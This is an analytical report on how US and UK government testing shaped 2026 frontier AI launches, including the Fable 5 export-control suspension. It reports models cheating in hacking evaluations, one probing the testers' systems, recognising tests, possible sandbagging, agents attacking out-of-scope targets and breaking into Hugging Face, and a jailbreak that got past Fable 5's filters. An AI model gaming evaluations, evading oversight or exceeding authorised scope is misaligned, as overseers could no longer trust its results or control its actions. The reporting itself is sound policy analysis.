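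OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures from September 2025 are still the most direct evidence that government tests change safeguards. OpenAI repaired the two security holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent after the product's release, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it rebuilt its filters before or after a launch. The British team's work on OpenAI's biological protections is the most likely to have changed a launch, because it started about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, which left time for several rounds of attack and repair.

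A broader measure of progress is how long UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the work with developers was meant to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", which is a looser aim than fixing them before release.

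The 40-fold increase shows that safeguards improved, but not how much of the improvement came from government testing and how much from the developers' own work. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so the hours a skilled person needs to break a safeguard may be a poor guide to how long it will hold.

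### Why a result can be too low or too high

Some features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. UK AISI limits the tokens for each small task to 2.5 million so that it can compare results over time, and it connects the models to their tools with fairly simple software. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A determined attacker could spend more, use better software or guide the model by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was only $168 per run, so the cost would not stop many attackers.

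Other features of the tests make models look stronger. In The Last Ones, for example, a model is not penalised for setting off alarms, while a real company's staff might notice the intrusion and cut it off. A high score shows that a model can attack a particular kind of target under favourable conditions, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety, since the model might have succeeded with more time or better tools.

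#### Cheating

A model can also get the right answer by cheating. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, UK AISI used an AI monitor to search the records of its hacking tests for actions that broke the rules. Every model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some looked for solutions online or probed the testing software for the answer.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These are minimum figures because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

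Asking the models didn't help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. CAISI also found cheating in its own agent tests, where models got hold of solutions or exploited the scoring.

One British test had an error that made its task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

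#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results on GPT-6 Astra. The effect could have distorted the results in either direction, because the model may have attacked the software projects if it judged them fake and therefore harmless to attack, or behaved better than usual if it judged that it was being watched.

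The problem is greater for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can't break into a well-defended network just because it detects that the network is simulated. But it could hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten ways of detecting it.

Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Despite the researchers' initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was a single experiment, so it doesn't show how often models recognise a test.

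Developers have the same problem with their own tests. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to expand on the limits of its behaviour tests. OpenAI now cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because of its findings about the model's awareness of tests.

#### Late changes and short access

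The two results for Mythos Preview also show why the date of a test matters. The developer may keep training or adjusting a model after testers get it, so a later version with the same name may be stronger than the one they tested. Testing the final version avoids this but leaves less time before the launch.

Difficult tests are also slow. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 12 runs of that length in a row would take about three weeks. Testers can do the runs in parallel, but they still have to check the records afterwards. UK AISI warns that time pressure may prevent outside testers from checking thoroughly enough to be confident in their results.

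#### What the tests leave out

Both governments concentrate on hacking, weapons and other threats to security. UK AISI also studies persuasion, attempts by models to sabotage safety research, and whether chatbots admit to being AI, but most of its 2026 reports on particular models were about hacking.

A model could do well in all these tests and still handle an ordinary job badly. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking could miss a serious mistake along the way.

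### CAISI's budget, leadership and silence

CAISI, now CAISSI, has $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published on 8 November. Running the models uses little of a budget this size. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. But designing a new range took UK AISI five months, and CAISSI, with less money, will find it harder to keep replacing tests that have become too easy for models.

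The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns held the job for four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned within months. Since then, the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

CAISI's public reports stopped in June. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources, says officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing assessments while the government put the June executive order into effect. The centre was also told to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It continued to test models internally.

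The report describes a dispute over who should run the testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's ability to do sophisticated tests. OpenAI may also prefer a civilian tester it already knows to a classified review by security agencies. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, warned that an overzealous process could slow releases, whoever ran it.

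Asked about the change, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that "the entire administration is working closely together". She said Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. In the quoted remarks, she didn't explain why the reports had to stop.

Some of CAISI's findings still reached the public after the halt. In July UK AISI published a joint assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was behind the leading closed American models at hacking. NIST also announced a new platform for grading AI models that month (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But regular public reports on American models did not resume, and in August members of Congress began asking why they had stopped.

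Without those reports, outsiders can't check the methods, compare CAISI's findings with the developer's or see whether a company launched a model despite a bad result. UK AISI also discloses results selectively, but the reports on Mythos Preview and Zero Energy contain enough detail for others to criticise how the tests were designed.

The centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former government officials told the Associated Press that it informally reports to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

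The story doesn't identify any finding that the White House changed, so there is better evidence of a risk to the centre's independence than of actual interference. But outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change, because the centre no longer publishes its assessments.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from his science and technology advisers. The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether companies comply with the White House Accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also being encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders to do it.

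## Launches in 2026 under voluntary review

In June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners before the public, and said the US government had asked it to. No other frontier launch in 2026 has come with a public statement that the government asked for a change. In those cases, officials may have influenced the company's decision, or the company may have reached the same decision by itself.

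The evidence for each case belongs in one of four groups:

- documented influence, where the company or the government says on the record that officials asked for the change, and the other side doesn't deny it;
- influence claimed by one side, where one party or an unnamed source describes it and the other party disputes it or hasn't confirmed it;
- possible but undocumented influence, where officials had the model or were discussing the launch beforehand, but nobody has said publicly that they asked for the outcome;
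- no sign of influence, where nothing public connects officials with the decision.

A launch can involve several decisions, such as who gets the model first and when everyone else does, so the groups apply to each decision rather than to the whole launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a program meant to protect the world's most critical software. *White House Weighs Controlled Mythos Access as OpenAI Launches Vetted Cyber Model*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, puts the number of partners at roughly 40 to 50.

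Unnamed government organisations had already tested the model, but neither Anthropic nor the organisations have published what the organisations recommended. Anthropic says it restricted the model because it is skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. That is enough to explain the restriction, since a cautious company might well keep such a model from the public even if no official asked it to.

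There is also some evidence that US officials did not ask for restrictions on Mythos Preview before its launch in April. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the June request to OpenAI as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Government testers could still have influenced the Mythos Preview launch through informal advice, but this is undocumented and the case for it is weak.

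According to a news report reposted by the website Sarkari Forms, the administration asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more companies and to more organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure. By early June Anthropic had expanded Glasswing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic may have waited for the government to agree, waited for a while and then gone ahead, or ignored the request.

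The government was also a possible customer. The White House budget office said in an April memo that federal agencies might get a modified version of Mythos once safeguards were in place. Officials therefore had more than one reason to talk to Anthropic, so a meeting doesn't by itself show that anyone was reviewing a launch.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed the US government its launch plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol before releasing the model. The exact date isn't public, but a source told Axios that the two sides had been working together since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

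The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science and technology office then asked OpenAI to start with a small set of partners. The source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. In Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, a source said both OpenAI and the administration saw the model as "on par" with Mythos.

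OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in its launch post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote. It also said it had told the government who the partners were. No other case has evidence this strong, because OpenAI made the decision itself and publicly gave the reason the same day.

The preview went to 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Bloomberg. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public two days later.

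#### What the request changed

For 13 days, only a small group of organisations had the model. It is hard to say how much of that delay the government caused, because OpenAI's launch post gives the company's own reasons for a phased release, including the model's large jump in capability and the limits of its tests. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI planned to have people attack the model for two more weeks before the full launch.

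If OpenAI had intended to open the model to everyone on 26 June, the request delayed the public launch by up to 13 days. If the company needed two more weeks of testing anyway, the request may not have delayed the launch, and changed only who could use the model during those weeks. The first explanation fits better with a memo to staff in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later". But OpenAI hasn't published its original launch plan, which would settle the matter.

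OpenAI's own safety rules are a weaker explanation here than in some of the other cases. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which protections a model needs. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself.

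There is no similar evidence that the government changed the model's safeguards. The launch post already describes a system that can pause an answer while a larger model checks the conversation, so OpenAI had built it before CAISI's additional testing. CAISI hasn't published its findings, and OpenAI hasn't named any protection it added because of them.

#### Who made the decision

Accounts differ on how much power officials had. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. But Altman said in his memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Sources cited in the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned Altman not to release the model publicly without agencies' approval.

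When the public launch was announced, a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected this description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

Each account serves the interests of the side that gave it. A company may want to blame the government for a restriction that customers dislike, and the White House had just issued an order disclaiming any mandatory preclearance. The accounts are also partly compatible, because OpenAI could have decided not to launch while officials objected even though it didn't legally need their permission. The government had used export controls that same month to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, so OpenAI had a recent example of what officials could do to a developer.

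The request for a limited preview is therefore documented. In the statement quoted by Axios, the White House denied giving permission but did not deny asking for the limited preview. Only one side claims that OpenAI needed approval for the public launch on 9 July.

#### Two OpenAI models without a reported limit

Officials don't appear to have asked for restrictions every time they tested a new model. The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul reported that OpenAI confirmed giving GPT-5.5 to the American government for national-security testing before the public launch, and there is no report that officials asked for a smaller release. Government access to models before launch may be common, and requests to limit a release much rarer.

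On 22 June, four days before the Sol preview, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for defensive security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that it rivalled Mythos at hacking but met much less political resistance than Anthropic's models had. OpenAI had designed GPT-5.5-Cyber for a restricted group of institutional users, so officials had less to ask. The difference suggests that the planned audience mattered as well as the model's abilities, although two launches in one week are too few to establish a rule.

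### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own rules offer a good explanation for the limits on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical threshold for hacking, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September with selected organisations and reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

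UK AISI tested Astra before the release, so at least one government had a chance to influence the launch. OpenAI has not said when the institute received the model or which of its findings arrived before the company decided on the restrictions. The institute's worrying results could have contributed to the August pause if it found them in July, but by late August OpenAI had already stopped some of the work.

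The timing also fits an explanation unrelated to pre-release testing. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which gave the company an urgent reason to tighten its controls. An outsider who saw only the August pause and the September restrictions couldn't tell whether the breach, the Preparedness Framework or a conversation with officials caused them.

OpenAI named the government as a reason for the June preview, but the known accounts of Astra's launch contain no similar statement. This is slight evidence that the government made no formal request about Astra. However, OpenAI might have been less willing to discuss a request the second time, or officials might have offered advice that the company didn't consider a request. The government may therefore have influenced the Astra launch, but there is no documentation that it did.

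### Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for a limited group of cybersecurity defenders. Google said in its announcement that it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access" while it gradually expanded access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. It also said it would use early testers' feedback to improve the model's protections.

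Google's statement confirms that American officials were involved, but not that they asked for the limits. The wider release may have depended on the government's process, or the two may have happened at the same time by coincidence. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports, in paraphrase, that Google would release the model widely only after it had finished testing with US agencies and trusted partners. Google's quoted words are less definite. If the paraphrase is accurate, Google let the testing affect its launch date, even if nobody asked it to.

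Google's existing controlled-access program, Fairwind, was another reason to start small. The defenders got Argon through it. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported at the beginning of September that Google had released a cybersecurity version of the less powerful Gemini 3.8 Flash through Fairwind, which was open to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and organisations that maintain widely used software. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that Google vets the participants and prohibits them from sharing their access.

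Google made Argon generally available on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Developers, businesses and subscribers could use it, but people on the free version of Gemini still couldn't (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Google reserved a version with specialised hacking abilities for vetted defenders and planned to add hundreds of participants to Fairwind (The News International, *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*). The restriction on that version outlasted the preview, so it looks more like Google's normal policy than a temporary hold while officials finished their work.

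Argon's restricted period lasted 13 days, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Companies often run previews for a couple of weeks, so the match is no evidence that both periods resulted from a government request.

The sequence also differs from the one in the June executive order, which gives officials a covered model before trusted partners get it. Google's partners already had Argon while the company was engaged in the government's process. Officials may have received the model weeks earlier and continued testing, or they may have started late. Google hasn't said when officials received Argon or whether the government designated it a covered model.

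Government influence on Argon is possible but undocumented. The case for it is stronger than it is for Mythos Preview's initial restriction, because Google mentioned the government's process in the same sentence as its plan to widen access.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was the most drastic release decision of the year, and it has no known connection with government review. The company had planned a public launch for October but had dropped the plan by 28 September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what users had authorised it to do. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers.

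An indirect link is conceivable. UK AISI had found a similar problem in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes attacked targets outside its permitted limits. That result may have helped OpenAI's researchers recognise the danger in the new version, but none of the accounts makes this connection, and there is no public evidence that any government had access to GPT-6.1 Astra. Evidence that officials had tested it before the decision would place this case among those where government review possibly had an influence.

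GPT-6.1 Astra is also a reason to be cautious about the other cases. If UK AISI had tested the model in early September and OpenAI had shelved it three weeks later, many people would probably have credited the institute, even if the company's own researchers had been the reason.

As with GPT-6 Astra, government review may have influenced the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, but no influence is documented. British testers had the model before its release, but OpenAI hasn't credited them with its tighter protections.

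Anthropic decided on 30 November to move the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei wanted more time to protect the model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

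Accounts differ on whether Anthropic had also stopped releasing finished models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carries a CNN report, says the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur and KTVU describe only a delay in training. A pause on general releases would affect users immediately, while a delay in training affects them only when the next model would have been ready.

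There is no sign that the government influenced the change. Amodei didn't mention a government request in his explanation, and pre-release testing of the delayed model couldn't have caused the change, since Anthropic hadn't started training it. Amodei has, however, called for laws that would give regulators power over training as well as release.

### How the decisions compare

| Decision | Had a government tested or discussed the model? | Who says officials wanted this outcome? | Evidence of influence |
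|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations** | Yes | Nobody on record | Possible but undocumented |
| **Anthropic holds off on widening access to Mythos Preview** | Yes | A reposted news report describes the request, but not Anthropic's response | Claimed by one side |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol goes to a small group first** | Yes | OpenAI | Documented |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol goes public on 9 July** | Yes | An unnamed source says officials cleared it; the White House denies this | Claimed by one side |
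| **OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities** | Yes | Nobody on record | Possible but undocumented |
| **Gemini 4 Argon goes to vetted defenders first** | Yes, but the starting date isn't public | Nobody on record | Possible but undocumented |
| **OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra** | Not known | Nobody on record | No sign |
| **Anthropic delays training its next model** | The model didn't exist yet | Nobody on record | No sign |

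A single dated document could change how several of these decisions are classified. For Argon, the most useful one would be Google's launch plan from before officials first saw the model. If Google had already planned to limit access to Fairwind partners for two weeks, the government probably didn't cause the restriction. Government influence would be much more likely if Google had planned to open the model to paying customers on 30 September and changed the plan after meeting with officials. If Google said publicly that officials had asked for the change, and the government didn't deny it, the case would count as documented influence.

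The dates of UK AISI's reports to OpenAI would help show whether the institute influenced the company's decisions about GPT-6 Astra. If a report recommended restricting the model's hacking functions and OpenAI later cited it in a decision, that would show influence, even if the institute never asked for a delay. It would show only that the two agreed if OpenAI had already settled the restrictions when the report arrived.

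The claim about Mythos Preview's expansion would be stronger if Anthropic confirmed the request and said which organisations had to wait. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have gone ahead with GPT-5.6 Sol's public launch if officials had still objected on 9 July. A message in which OpenAI made the launch conditional on their agreement would support the source's account, while one that set the date regardless would support the White House's.

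Evidence can also weaken a documented case. For example, if OpenAI had already decided in May to begin with the same 20 partners, the government's request in June, though real, would have had no effect.

### Why the cases can't give a success rate

These cases are a handful of decisions by three companies, and most are public because something unusual happened. Reporters are more likely to investigate a powerful model that the public can't have than one that passes its tests and launches on schedule. Outsiders can match very few of CAISI's evaluations to a launch. The one documented request among these cases therefore doesn't show what share of launches officials influence.

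The bias could make government intervention look more common than it is, because restricted launches attract attention. But it could also make intervention look less common, because officials and companies can agree on changes privately. If a company agreed to drop a risky function before announcing a model, outsiders would see no sign of the change.

Developers' internal safety rules also make the effect of government review hard to isolate, because the same test result can lead both the developer and officials to favour a small first release. The clearest case would be a model that officials wanted to restrict even though the developer's rules clearly allowed its release to everyone. GPT-5.6 Sol comes closest, since OpenAI had placed it below the Critical threshold, but the company also had its own reasons for a gradual launch.

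It was also reviewed under improvised arrangements. In late July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether the framework was truly voluntary were still unclear. The administration finished the framework days later but didn't publish it. Since then, there has been no comparable public confirmation of a request to limit a launch, which could mean that officials now make fewer requests or that companies no longer talk about them.

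## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. The order was legally binding, unlike the government's request two weeks later that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI could lawfully have refused. The suspension is the main evidence for the claim that American review is voluntary in name only.

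### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with its strictest safeguards yet against use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | Anthropic launches both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
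| **12 June** | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign access | No customers | No customers |
| **26 June** | Commerce drops the requirement for listed users of Mythos 5 | No customers | Listed US organisations, as Anthropic reconnects them |
| **30 June** | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | No customers | The same US organisations |
| **1 July** | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public | US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

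The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spent part of that day in tense calls with officials. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The Commerce Department threatened it with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about the letter. The order covered Anthropic employees who weren't American citizens, but it didn't cover the company's older models, according to Fortune (2026).

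The shutdown also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. By 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain organisations to use Mythos 5. Those organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff no longer needed a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order for another four days.

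### How a letter can require a licence

American export-control law lets the Commerce Department decide which goods, software and technical information need a government licence before a company sends them abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally publishes its rules, but it can also require one company to get a licence for particular transactions by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually involves.

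Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

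The order covered people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a machine's controlled design to a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Canada, although neither she nor the design has left California. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents.

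*The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This would explain why the government responded to a concern about one model's safeguards with a restriction based on nationality. An American criminal could have misused Fable 5 just as easily as a foreign one, but the order's terms would have let the American keep access.

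### The disputed points of law

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

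Using a model over the internet probably doesn't count as an export. A customer sends Fable 5 a request and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

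Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a reply Commerce might make: access may give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. The essay finds this argument weak. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

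The government had a better case on Anthropic's own staff, because employees who handle the weights do receive the technology itself. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that this part of the order could have kept some of the researchers best able to fix the problem from working on it. Three days after the order, before the letter was public, he called the government's authority plausible. One theory he discusses is that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. But the letter, which Bloomberg later published, named the two models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer.

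Commerce also applied the rule on military intelligence far beyond the countries it concerns. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person worldwide on that basis.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the law sets out for emerging technologies. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked for the evidence behind the order and the conditions for ending it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the kind of letter used to impose the order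 didn't require one.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and there is no reported ruling on whether they were lawful. The next developer to receive such a letter would therefore face the same uncertainty and, like Anthropic, would have to comply before disputing the order.

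### Why officials acted, and why Anthropic objected

Both sides trace the order to a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the order came only after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone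 call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments.

Anthropic replied on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It disagreed that a narrow weakness justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

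Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that the company tested older and weaker models on the same flaws. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified them, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic also explained that it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. In its view, the reported method got some of those requests past the filters but did not give access to the model's dangerous abilities.

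If these results are right, the report itself gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it had used, and other companies could contradict it. Officials have published no technical evidence for their side. They could still have reasonably worried that someone who had found one small gap in Fable 5's protections might find a larger one, a risk the comparison doesn't address. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. How worrying the report was depends on how likely someone was to find a larger gap, and neither side has published an estimate.

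It is also unclear what officials asked for before they sent the letter. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that it had refused a request to withdraw the model. The four House members asked Lutnick whether the company had refused such a request and how long it had to respond, but no answer from him is public.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the label in August as a violation of the company's constitutional rights. That ruling concerned a different agency and a different law, so it is not evidence of why Commerce acted in June.

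### What governments had tested before the launch

Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's testing is well documented, because the system card describes it and a minister confirmed in Parliament that the institute had early access. Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence of the US government's testing, and the company doesn't say which agency did it or how long the agency had.

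Neither government is reported to have objected to the launch. American officials then acted within days on a finding from a private company. Their own testers may have missed the weakness, or seen something similar and thought it unimportant. Either way, taking part in voluntary testing didn't protect Anthropic from a later order.

Testing for universal jailbreaks also couldn't have settled the June dispute, because both sides were arguing about a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had said at launch that some narrow jailbreaks would probably be found. There was no agreed standard for how serious one had to be before a government or company should act on it.

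### What Anthropic changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view of the old safeguards, it supports Anthropic's position that the original danger was small. But CAISI hasn't published its findings.

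The government affected the return of Fable 5 more clearly than its first launch. Officials determined when the public could use the model again, and Anthropic says it worked closely with them while building the new filter. The first launch, on 9 June, went ahead with no known change at the government's request.

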